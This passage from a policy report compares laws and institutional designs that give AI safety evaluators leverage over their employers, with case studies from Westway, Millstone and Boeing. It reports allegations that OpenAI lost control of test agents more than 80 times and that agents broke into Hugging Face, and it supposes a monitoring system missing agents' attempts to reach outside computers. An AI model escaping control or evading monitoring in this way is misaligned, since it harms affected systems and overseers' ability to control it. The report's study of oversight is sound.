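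Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and failed to follow its own policies. He also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and he accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said it has worked constructively with his office.

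The suit could help safety staff in a way that SB 53 does not, by making their warnings part of a state's case. Bonta quotes a public warning from current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI. If the case reaches discovery, his lawyers could also demand the warnings that two employees reportedly gave executives months before the break-in.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to METR's guide for staff at AI companies, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the act resembles SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to write more detailed frameworks. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and $3 million for later ones.

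The Act relies on New York's general whistleblower law, which protects more people than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees, and a danger to a single person can be enough to trigger protection. A contractor who tests models in New York therefore has protection that one in San Francisco lacks. But the law generally protects only people who work in New York, and most frontier developers are based in California.

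Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement that would have begun in 2030.

An auditor could find a skipped test even if no employee reports it. The audits will help an overruled evaluator more if auditors read the original test results, interview staff in private and, like the overseer at Millstone, report directly to the regulator. Annual audits are also slow by the industry's standards, since about five models could appear between audits at Anthropic's 2026 pace of one Mythos-class release every 72 days.

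### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers developers that sell powerful general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Most of the leading companies have signed its code of practice, which explains how to comply. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it complies. Signatories were expected to follow the code from August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules a year later.

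The code deals with the working conditions of safety staff more directly than any of the American laws. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories must let staff challenge decisions about risk, give risk teams enough resources, and keep them independent and "incentivized to correctly estimate risk". An evaluator with $10 million of the company's shares arguably has an incentive to underestimate it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

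Evaluators must also have enough time and access, and independent outside evaluators must test most new models. The code requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably have to be reported even if it caused no deaths or injuries.

Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who acquires information about systemic risks while working for the company and gives it to the authorities. This wording seems to include contractors and outside evaluators. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it covers employees only if EU law governs their contracts. A researcher in San Francisco can use the Commission's online reporting tool but would have to rely mainly on the company's promise for protection. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators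 among the people a covered employee may tell.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size, so the deterrent does not shrink as the company grows. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. This is the closest equivalent in any of these laws to a nuclear regulator's power over a licence. But many of the duties use words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which leave much room to dispute whether a developer has broken them.

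### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary but now has deadlines. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The accord covers developers across the country, including Meta, which did not sign the European code. The accord's auditors could start work more than a year before those in Illinois. But an employee cannot sue if a company breaks a promise in the accord. Several of the companies also had safety teams already, including OpenAI when it released models without the risk tiers it had promised. A new team would add little unless its members could delay a release or take a dispute to the auditor.

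Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so each company will choose its auditor before it knows what standards the auditor will apply.

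## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Reluctant employers mostly changed course when outsiders knew about a problem and could impose serious consequences for ignoring it, as happened at Westway and Millstone and with OpenAI's exit terms. Job protection affected the advocates more than the projects they objected to. Research on government analysts and on ethics staff at technology companies mostly fits this pattern. But much of that research relies on interviews, and well-known cases are a poor sample of all the arguments between safety staff and their managers.

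### Nine decisions compared

The table rates nine decisions on the five conditions. A record counts as visible if outsiders could obtain the warning while the employer could still change the decision. The ratings are judgments, and a reader could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Decision | Authority | Job protection | Visible record | Time | Outsider able to act | Project | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
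| Westway landfill, 1977–85 | Partly: a finding of serious harm barred the permit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: a federal court | Abandoned | Overruled until the court intervened |
| Passport chip, 2003–05 | No | Yes | No | Yes, but little used | Partly: public critics | Delayed a year, with safeguards added | None identified |
| Border radio tags, 2004–07 | Partly | Weak: relied on the secretary's support | Partly | Partly | Partly: Congress and the press | Dropped, officially because the tags did not work | Influential until she resigned |
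| Millstone refuelling, 1992–98 | No | On paper | Yes | Yes | Yes: a licensing regulator | Three reactors shut, two later restarted | Left the industry |
| EPA policies, 2025 | No | Yes, for most | Yes | Unclear | Partly: appeals bodies with no power over policy | No known change | 15 to 20 dismissed |
| OpenAI exit terms, 2024 | No | No | Yes, through leaks | Yes | Partly: the press | Withdrawn within a week | Had already left; kept his equity |
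| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | No | No | No | One week for the main risk tests | No | Released on schedule | Not known |
| OpenAI agent tests, 2026 | No | Partly, under state law | No | No | Only after the break-in | Went ahead; agents broke into Hugging Face | Not known |
| Anthropic training run, 2026 | Yes: the chief executive decided | Not tested | No | Yes | No | Delayed at least six weeks | No dispute reported |

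### Which conditions came with a changed decision

Six of the nine employers changed or dropped their plans, and in five of those cases an outsider had at least some power to cause problems for the employer. The court and the nuclear regulator, which had legal power over the project itself, had the largest effects. Critics and journalists won smaller concessions, such as a shielded passport cover and the end of a contract term.

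The passport critics did this with almost no help from inside, because the State Department's assessment did not mention the chip. A project can therefore improve even when its internal advocates have no visible influence.

The EPA letter does not fit the pattern. Its signers warned publicly, and most had tenure, but no policy is known to have changed. They objected to a whole programme of deregulation, and the board hearing their appeals can reinstate employees but has no power to restore a rule. The Westway plaintiffs, by contrast, challenged a single permit before a judge who could void it.

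Anthropic's delay is an exception in the opposite direction, because it happened even though nobody outside the company could have required it. The conditions matter less when the person in charge already agrees with the warning, so the delay is poor evidence of how an evaluator would fare in a dispute with that person.

Job protection is a poor predictor of what happens to a project. George Galatis had little protection in practice, yet his complaint helped keep three reactors shut, while tenured EPA staff lost their jobs without changing anything, as far as is publicly known. Formal authority was rare, and the Westway biologists came closest to having it because their finding had a legal consequence. OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but that alone was not enough to make the dismissal last.

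Good evidence seems to take time to gather, but having the time does not guarantee that anyone will gather it. State Department staff, for example, discussed skimming two years before the department asked for tests.

The table cannot show which condition was responsible for the outcomes. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. A visible record and an outsider able to act also tend to occur together, because outsiders publicise warnings and are also drawn in by them.

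### Whether ownership explains the results

Westway was a public project and Millstone a private one, but both employers had to stop. Both cases had a written record, enough time and an outsider with legal power. The two privacy cases differed even though both employers were federal departments. After accounting for the five conditions, ownership explains little of the remaining differences between the cases.

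Whether an employer is public or private explains much of who gets the conditions that support internal safety advocates. NEPA, the Freedom of Information Act, civil service tenure and the First Amendment bind the government but not private employers. Congress gave workers in the private nuclear industry some equivalents through licensing and a whistleblower law, so these conditions are possible at private companies too.

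Competition may distinguish AI developers from the other employers. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) share Anthropic's doubt that a developer can make the world safer by pausing on its own. Westway's backers also faced a deadline, but no rival agency was going to build the highway first.

The comparison relies heavily on Millstone, the only private employer in the table with a licensing regulator. Nobody has yet observed a frontier developer under similar conditions.

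### Where analysts sit in government agencies

Stuart Shapiro, a political scientist at Rutgers University, studied less dramatic disputes in *Structure and Process* (Shapiro, 2017). He interviewed 16 people who worked on cost-benefit analysis of regulations and 16 who worked on environmental impact assessment. Together they had conducted or reviewed more than a thousand analyses.

Shapiro found that analysts who were independent of the office making a decision were more likely to challenge its preferred option. But the office brought them in later, and their distance may have limited their long-term effect on the agency's culture. Despite these disadvantages, the analysts clearly preferred independence.

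Shapiro and Stanley (2016), in *Economists in the Bureaucracy*, explain why it helps for economists to work outside the office writing a regulation. When economists work inside that office, managers who want the regulation appraise their performance. One of the 15 economists interviewed said that as long as those managers write the appraisals, "they will get the results they want". Another described getting included in discussions early as "an ongoing campaign".

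They also compared quality scores for the analyses behind 108 major regulations proposed between 2008 and 2012. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, had scored each analysis out of 60 for its openness, its rigour and how much the agency used it. The average score was 26.55 when only economists in the rule-writing office did the analysis, 30.44 when a separate office also took part, and 30.52 when a separate office did it alone.

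The gap of about four points is in the expected direction, but the samples were small and it was not statistically significant. Even the best group averaged only about half the available marks. If the difference is real, adding a second office helped about as much as moving the economists out altogether.

In *Agency Economists* (2019), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, declined to recommend any one way of placing economists within an agency. The Federal Trade Commission keeps its economists in a central bureau, the Energy Department places them under the offices that write its rules, and the EPA does both. The Conference warned that even in a mixed arrangement, economists in a rule-writing office may hurt their careers by telling the central office that an analysis is poor. A background report for the Conference concluded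 that central or mixed arrangements may produce more thorough and objective analysis, but that agencies may then give it less weight.

Homeland Security's first privacy officer had something like the mixed arrangement. AI developers face the same trade-off between independence and early access. METR is more independent of Anthropic than any employee could be, but it gets Anthropic's models late. Anthropic's own evaluators can start earlier, but they depend on the company for their pay and promotion.

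These government studies provide less evidence than one would expect from their number. Shapiro and Stanley describe their interviews as part of the research for Shapiro's 2016 book, and The Washington Post's *Here's how federal agencies can write more effective regulations* (2019) attributes the 32 interviews to the same book, so the two publications probably rely on many of the same people. None of the interviewees was testing whether a different position would have changed a particular decision.

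Shapiro's work also suggests that public comment alone puts little pressure on decision-makers. *Can Analysis of Policy Decisions Spur Participation?* (Shapiro, 2018) drew on interviews with 48 analysts and found that public participation was very uneven. Dense analysis may have put some people off, and decision-makers ignored some mass letter-writing campaigns.

### Ethics and responsible-AI staff at technology companies

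Before frontier developers published their safety frameworks, large technology companies employed people to find harm in AI products. Most of these employees worked on problems such as bias and privacy, with little attention to catastrophic risks, but they had to persuade the same kind of manager.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people. Most were current or former ethics workers, but four of the 25 worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers also observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They contacted more than 150 people for interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

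Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics workers, but the workers lacked the authority to require changes before a launch. They relied on persuasion, and some avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and talked about product quality instead. Product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when a serious objection would delay its release. Managers wanted numerical proof that a change was worth making, which was hard to provide for a harm that had not yet happened.

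Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the ethics workers depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another participant had started the AI ethics work at a company but left because he expected to become a whistleblower with "no protections in place". Of six product managers who answered a separate query from the researchers, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

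A few participants worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive cases to a committee. They mostly approved of this, which suggests that an internal rule can partly substitute for an outsider. Participants also agreed that regulation would make executives take the work seriously, especially if it carried fines, though some worried about rules that treated every product alike.

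Later research suggests that these jobs became more established but not much more powerful. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialised roles, routine fairness tests and review committees. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development.

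Many practitioners told researchers that they used existing or expected regulation to win their managers' support. However, in finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. The State Department's seven-paragraph privacy assessment was a similar response to a legal duty.

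Two studies from 2025 add detail on how warnings get lost. Some product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* had done little about responsible AI because they assumed another team was handling it. In *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there*, a manager found an expert on disability access who could help with an AI product, then lost the contact in a reorganisation and layoffs.

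The evidence is thinnest for the companies most relevant to this report. Deng and colleagues, five of whom work at Microsoft, say future researchers should study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Most existing studies concern older kinds of machine learning. Two-thirds used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who do this work also have an interest in saying that it needs more support, although their complaint is very consistent.

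Outsiders may soon be able to observe less of what AI companies develop. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in the study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

### What well-known cases can and cannot establish

Westway is famous because a court stopped it. Arguments that biologists won inside a Corps district office left no trial record, and neither did most of the arguments they lost. Choosing cases that reached a court, a regulator or a newspaper may therefore make outsiders look more important than they are. The missing cases could change the conclusion in either direction, depending on whether internal advocates mostly won or lost them.

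These cases may leave out quieter disputes, which is a serious problem for any claim about how often outside leverage works. It is less of a problem for explaining how leverage worked in a particular case. Finding more disputes would not change the fact that the Corps issued the Westway permit over the objections of three federal agencies, or that the project stopped only after a judge voided the permit.

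The interview studies help a little because the researchers did not choose people for their role in a scandal. But Ali and colleagues interviewed at most one in six of the people they approached, and people under the strictest confidentiality agreements were probably the least likely to take part.

Influence that leaves no trace is hard for either side of the argument to use as evidence. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, point out that an assessment duty may stop an agency from ever proposing a damaging project, which is very difficult to document. Serge Taylor's explanation predicts this kind of influence where a lawsuit is possible, so finding it at a company that nobody can sue would count against his explanation. The ethics workers did have some influence of this kind, changing products by making allies and getting involved early, but they met more resistance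 when their advice threatened a launch date. Persuasion can evidently work without outsiders, but there is little evidence that it works when delay is expensive.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after an internal challenge, which they consider more revealing than how often somebody stopped a project. Counting changed decisions would still miss proposals that managers dropped before anyone had to object.

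The courts may also be getting credit for what new staff and professional norms achieved. In the 1970s the Army Corps of Engineers created environmental units in more than 35 offices and hired several hundred specialists. According to Ortolano and Shepherd, some of these specialists learned to stop or modify harmful projects through internal politics. Specialists who care about the environment may oppose such projects even when no one can sue.

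The legal duty and public opposition partly caused the hiring, so hiring is not a fully separate explanation. It was also not enough at Westway, where the Corps had its own biologists and still called the harm "minor".

Norms may explain more of the differences between AI companies, which work under much the same law. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that senior researchers left OpenAI over its approach to safety and founded Anthropic, and that other safety-focused staff later followed them. The makeup of Anthropic's staff may explain its decision to delay a training run better than any condition in the table does.

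Evidence from other countries suggests that staff and a written duty are often not enough. Under Ferdinand Marcos, the Philippines adopted a law with wording similar to NEPA's, but economic development ministries obstructed it. In Australia between 1975 and 1985, the minister proposing a project decided whether it needed an assessment, and citizens could not sue unless the project directly harmed them. The national government required fewer than ten full statements a year, for about 4 per cent of the proposals it considered significant.

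Ortolano and Shepherd report that where assessment shaped planning, someone, such as an environmental agency or a citizen in court, could block a project. These countries differed from the United States in many other ways, including the Philippines' dictatorship under Marcos, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the courts.

The U.S. Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on deference allows a rough test of Taylor's view. If the agencies' biologists keep their influence as lawsuits become harder to win, professional norms must matter more than Taylor thought. But agencies have also shortened their reviews and made public drafts optional, so a loss of influence would have several possible causes.

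## Assessment duties that would give AI safety staff outside leverage

A law that only required AI developers to write assessments would do little for the people who test their models, because a manager could still overrule an evaluator without anyone outside the company finding out. Laws in other industries make this harder, for example by protecting the assessor's job or sending the findings to a regulator. Several bills in Congress would apply parts of these laws to AI.

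### How a duty to assess can produce only paper

Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, so a law that requires assessments depends on their cooperation. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, doubts that such a law would soon make companies consider harm early enough to change a design, because companies would interpret it with their profits and legal risks in mind. He expects it to do better at producing documents that help legislators write later rules, since even partial compliance is useful for that.

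Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into employment discrimination law. Edelman found that companies met vague requirements by creating diversity offices and training courses, and that judges came to accept these as evidence of compliance even when the workplace was no fairer. A safety team and a long system card could satisfy a vague AI law in the same way.

Fear of liability can make safety assessments less candid. If a company's lawyers expect an accident victim to quote an assessment in court, they have a reason to delete an evaluator's blunt sentence about a failed test. A law should therefore punish a missing or dishonest assessment more heavily than an honest one that describes a dangerous model.

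Selbst's remedy is to require some minimum results, stated concretely, even when they cost the company money. A rule that gives evaluators 28 days with a model leaves less to interpret than one that gives them "adequate time". But a company could comply and still give evaluators too little computing power, which is roughly what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

An assessment duty for private companies may also face a free-speech challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services expose children to harmful content. The judges thought the state was probably forcing companies to give opinions about speech. A duty to report whether a model can break into a computer network should be easier to defend because it concerns what a product can do.

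### A named assessor whom the company may not punish

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer to monitor how they handle personal data. The company must involve the officer in all data protection matters in good time. It may not tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports to top management and is the regulator's contact at the company.

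A similar officer for AI safety would require little more from a developer than a senior salary and some time for consultation. The main weakness is that data protection officers only advise. A company can reject their advice, although European regulators recommend that it record why. It can also dismiss an officer for an unrelated reason, unless national law forbids this, as Germany's largely does.

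The officer can also be independent in name only. In 2020 Belgium's regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran the compliance, risk and audit departments, and so had to check those departments' decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves releases and also receives complaints about them, would probably fail the same test.

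### Boeing's certifying employees

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing engineers certify on its behalf that aircraft designs meet its rules. This gives them more authority than a data protection officer has, because Boeing needs the certificates to sell its aircraft. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they reported to it, but from 2009 Boeing chose and managed them.

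A House committee investigated the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the certifying employees who responded said they had faced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four certifying employees knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software behind the crashes activated. The committee found no evidence that any of the four had told the FAA.

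In 2020 Congress made it illegal for supervisors at companies like Boeing to interfere with certifying employees, such as by threatening them or giving them conflicting duties. The FAA must also approve each new certifying employee. But in 2024 an expert panel reported that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the order in which it furloughed staff. The next year the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, partly because an employee had allegedly pressed a certifying colleague to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

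The ban on interference places little burden on employers, since a supervisor has no legitimate reason to threaten someone who is certifying an aircraft. But it is hard to enforce when the employer controls pay. An AI law would have to cover equity as well as salary, because a developer could otherwise keep an evaluator employed but withhold their next grant of shares.

### Signed assessments, dissents and replies

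Someone who signs an assessment is answerable for it, but can also leave out colleagues' objections. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulated Millstone, an employee who disagrees with a document during its internal review can write a "non-concurrence". The responsible manager must answer it in writing, and both texts go to the official who will sign the document. The employee can ask the Commission to publish them.

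For an AI evaluator, an attached dissent would preserve the original warning even if managers softened the main assessment. At Westway, by contrast, the court had to obtain the working drafts at trial. The main burden would be on managers' time, though a team could write so many dissents that nobody reads them closely. A more likely problem is that employees won't write them. Some of the Commission's staff have reported that using its dissent procedures hurt their careers.

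A duty to reply stops a manager from filing a dissent away unanswered. The State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971, through which diplomats can criticise policy and normally get an answer within 30 to 60 working days. But the answer comes from the department, and no outsider has to see it. In 2017 about 1,000 diplomats used the channel to oppose President Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries, and the administration kept the ban. A reply therefore gives staff outside leverage only if someone with power over the decision reads it.

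The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require developers to give this kind of reply to an outside verifier. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would send a signed report to the developer and the department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough.

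The bill also gives verifiers a reason to record safety problems. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed proved inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. An evaluator employed by the developer has nearly the opposite incentive. But the bill does not require the report to include dissents from the verifier's team or the developer's.

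### A confidential record for the regulator or an auditor

US banks must open their files to federal examiners, who see a great deal that the public never does. Since 2006, the law has allowed banks to share legally privileged documents with these examiners without losing the privilege against anyone else. Bank staff can therefore write frankly to the regulator without giving what they write to everyone who might sue the bank.

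Under this option, a regulator may know about a problem and do too little. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and depositors had no way to find this out. The regulator also needs enough experts to read the files and enough security to protect them, so this option costs the government more than the others.

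The FRONTIER Act would require developers and verifiers to keep unredacted reports and their supporting materials for at least five years, and to show them to the Commerce Department or the Attorney General on request. It would exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but the developer would still have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and the department could review redactions that officials thought too broad. These records would include an evaluator's original test results only if the verifier had relied on them. A better rule would explicitly cover those results.

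### A waiting period before release or internal use

A company that wants to manufacture a new chemical in the United States must notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand. Until 2016, it could start production if the EPA took no action in that time. Now it must wait for the agency to decide whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk. The EPA often misses the deadline, so some companies wait much longer than 90 days.

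An AI law would face the same choice about what happens when the regulator doesn't respond. If the release can go ahead, an overworked regulator will let almost everything through. If the release must wait for approval, the law becomes a licensing system whose delays depend on the regulator's budget.

European data law has a more selective waiting period. If an assessment finds a high risk that the company cannot reduce, the company must consult the regulator before starting the project, and the regulator has eight weeks to advise, or 14 in complex cases. This spares low-risk projects but rewards a company for concluding that the remaining risk is not high. The Army Corps of Engineers had a similar incentive at Westway when it changed its description of the harm from "significant" to "minor". A waiting period for AI would work better if it applied to every major model, whatever the company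 concluded.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the minimum fine would be $100,000 for each day a model stayed available in breach of the law. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is less than 0.1 per cent of daily revenue.

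The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The first order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Suspension would be a powerful remedy in an emergency, but the Act has no waiting period, and an evaluator who has run out of time to test a model could not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

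### A right to sue

Employees, unlike the public, need a remedy for retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would provide one for people who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it would cover internal and external reports and bar contracts that commit employees to arbitration before a dispute arises. A version that Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026 would also protect contractors. But the Act would not require a developer to write or keep an assessment, so an employee might have the right to report a danger but little evidence of it.

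Members of the public would need a right to sue over a missing or false assessment. In federal court they would also have to show that the violation injured them personally, which is why one of EPIC's privacy cases failed. Congress could partly avoid this requirement by copying the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep up to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The Supreme Court allowed such suits in 2000, reasoning that the government had assigned part of its own claim. A federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that they violate the Constitution because the president does not appoint the people who bring them.

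Rewards encourage people with evidence to come forward, but they also attract weak claims, which cost companies money to defend against. Legislators could limit such claims by letting the public sue only over clear failures, such as a missing assessment, so that judges would not have to decide whether a model was safe enough.

### The bills before Congress

| Proposal | Main provision | Progress |
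|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees could sue over retaliation | Introduced May 2025; offered as a defence-bill amendment in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed outside verifiers and emergency suspension orders | Introduced July 2026; no House floor vote by mid-September |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Pre-release access for the National Security Agency | Introduced in 2026 |
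| Senate bill on early access | Federal reviewers would get models 45 days before release | Opponents blocked it in September 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Sponsors were pressing for a vote in September 2026 |

Several of these bills have support from both parties. The FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican, and its five original cosponsors include the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, and none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

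*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act comes from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft includes whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act does not. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to make an evaluator available if a verifier asked for an interview, but nothing in the bill would stop the developer from dismissing the evaluator afterwards.

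The bill would also stop states from requiring AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. This would probably override much of California's SB 53. SB 53's protection for employees might survive, because employment is not among the subjects the bill bars states from regulating. Employees who now report breaches of SB 53 could instead report breaches of the federal law, since California's general whistleblower statute also protects those reports.

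### Candour, delay, secrecy and expertise

The most serious objection to an open record is that staff will write less. Some of the best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. Since 1993 its members have known that the Fed will publish transcripts of their meetings after about five years. In a 2018 study, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used text analysis to compare what members said before and after 1993. Less experienced members came better prepared and cited more data after the change, but they also conformed more in the debate over policy. Hansen and his colleagues judged the overall effect positive. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had earlier found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman once they knew about the transcripts.

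Publication can improve analysis and still discourage dissent. An evaluator with unvested shares has more to lose than a central banker, and may be more cautious. This is a good reason to send dissents to a regulator in full and publish only a summary. Legislators could also keep the documents out of private lawsuits for damages, as federal law does with the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, but victims would then have to prove their case with other evidence.

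Developers can reasonably object that lawsuits would delay useful products. Under NEPA, opponents can challenge the quality of an assessment, and delays can be long because almost any long document has gaps. An AI law could avoid most of this delay by setting the waiting period in advance and letting only a public official ask a court to stop a release. The remaining delay would still harm anyone who would have benefited from the model sooner.

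Secrets can leak from governments as well as companies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the personal data of more than 20 million people from its human resources agency. A regulator that holds test results is a less attractive target than one that holds model weights, so Warner's bill carries more risk than a duty to share assessments. The FRONTIER Act would let developers make the auditors who check compliance with their safety frameworks read documents on the premises, and restrict the auditors' copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to prove later what a document contained.

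Outsiders often lack expertise. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers partly because they understood the aircraft better than its own staff did. Hiring consultants does not fully solve the problem. Selbst expects private assessors to depend financially on the companies they assess and to want a reputation for being easy to work with.

Attached dissents would reduce the expertise a regulator needs. It could start with the weakness an evaluator had identified and check whether the company's reply dealt with it, instead of searching for every weakness in the model. Judge Griesa was not a fish biologist, but he could see that the Corps had changed its conclusion without new data. This works only if someone inside the company notices the problem and is willing to write it down.

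### One combined duty

The following rules combine these options. The numbers are only illustrative, but the 28 days match the European code's 20 business days.

1. A large developer names a lead assessor for each new frontier model. It tells the regulator who this is, when the evaluators received the near-final version, and when it plans to release the model.
2. Evaluators get at least 28 days with that version before release. They get at least 14 days before the company uses the model for AI research or gives it broad access to internal systems. If a later change could make the model more dangerous, an outside auditor can restart the clock.
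3. The lead assessor signs an assessment that lists the tests, the results and any planned test that the team did not finish. Any evaluator can attach a dissent, which nobody else may edit.
4. The executive who decides on release answers each dissent in writing within five days.
5. The regulator and the auditor receive the assessment, dissents and replies when the people inside the company do. The company keeps the original test results for five years and shows them to either on request.
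6. The company waits 14 days after its last reply before releasing the model. The regulator can extend this once, by 30 days, if it gives written reasons. Any longer delay needs a court order.
7. Evaluators can discuss safety findings with the regulator and with outside evaluators that the regulator has licensed. They can sue over retaliation, and a court can restore their jobs and unvested equity. Before dismissing an evaluator, the company must send its written reasons to the evaluator and the regulator and wait 14 days, but it can cut off the evaluator's access to its systems immediately.
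8. On release, the company publishes the length of the testing window and a summary of each dissent and reply. The attorney general can sue over a missing or false assessment, and members of the public can ask a state court to order the company to publish a missing summary.

The rules do not give evaluators a veto. An executive can answer a dissent badly and still release the model if the regulator does nothing. The rules also do not cover internal chat messages or early drafts, so that staff can speculate without creating a legal document.

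### The duty applied to a one-week testing window

Suppose a developer gives its evaluators a near-final model a week before the planned launch, much as OpenAI reportedly did for its main risk tests of GPT-4o.

| Day | What happens | Who learns of it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluators receive the model | The regulator, which also sees the planned launch date | Warn the company that a launch on day 7 would be unlawful, or ask the attorney general to seek a court order |
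| 6 | An evaluator finds that the model helps with a difficult step in growing a virus | The lead assessor | Order more tests, since there are 22 days left |
| 28 | The lead assessor supports release with a new filter; the evaluator dissents because the team tested the filter for only two days | The executive, regulator and auditor | The executive can order more tests; the auditor can question the evaluator |
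| 33 | The executive replies that the filter blocked every attempt | The evaluator, regulator and auditor | The regulator can ask for the test results and check how many attempts there were |
| 47 | The waiting period ends and the company releases the model | The public, which reads the summary | Customers can hold off; journalists and legislators can ask questions |

The launch happens 40 days later than planned, or 70 if the regulator uses its extension. Without the duty, the evaluator would have had one day to investigate the finding about the virus. In California the evaluator could report the danger to the attorney general, but the model would probably be on sale before anyone replied.

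If the evaluators had already tested a nearly identical version, the extra weeks would be largely wasted. The auditor could have the power to shorten the period in such cases, but the company would then have a reason to choose an auditor who often agreed to. The regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors.

The company could also lie about day 0, but that would be risky because every evaluator would know when the model had arrived and could correct the date in a dissent.

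### The duty applied to a dismissal

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company learns that the company's monitoring system misses some attempts by its AI agents to reach outside computers. The employee finds a licensed outside evaluator on the regulator's list and describes the problem to a researcher there. The researcher can ask the company for access to investigate, or tell the regulator the same day.

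On 20 June a manager discovers the conversation and suspects that the evaluator also revealed how the company stores its model weights. The company can cut off the evaluator's access immediately to limit any further leak. On 22 June it sends its written reasons to the evaluator and the regulator, so it cannot dismiss the evaluator before 6 July.

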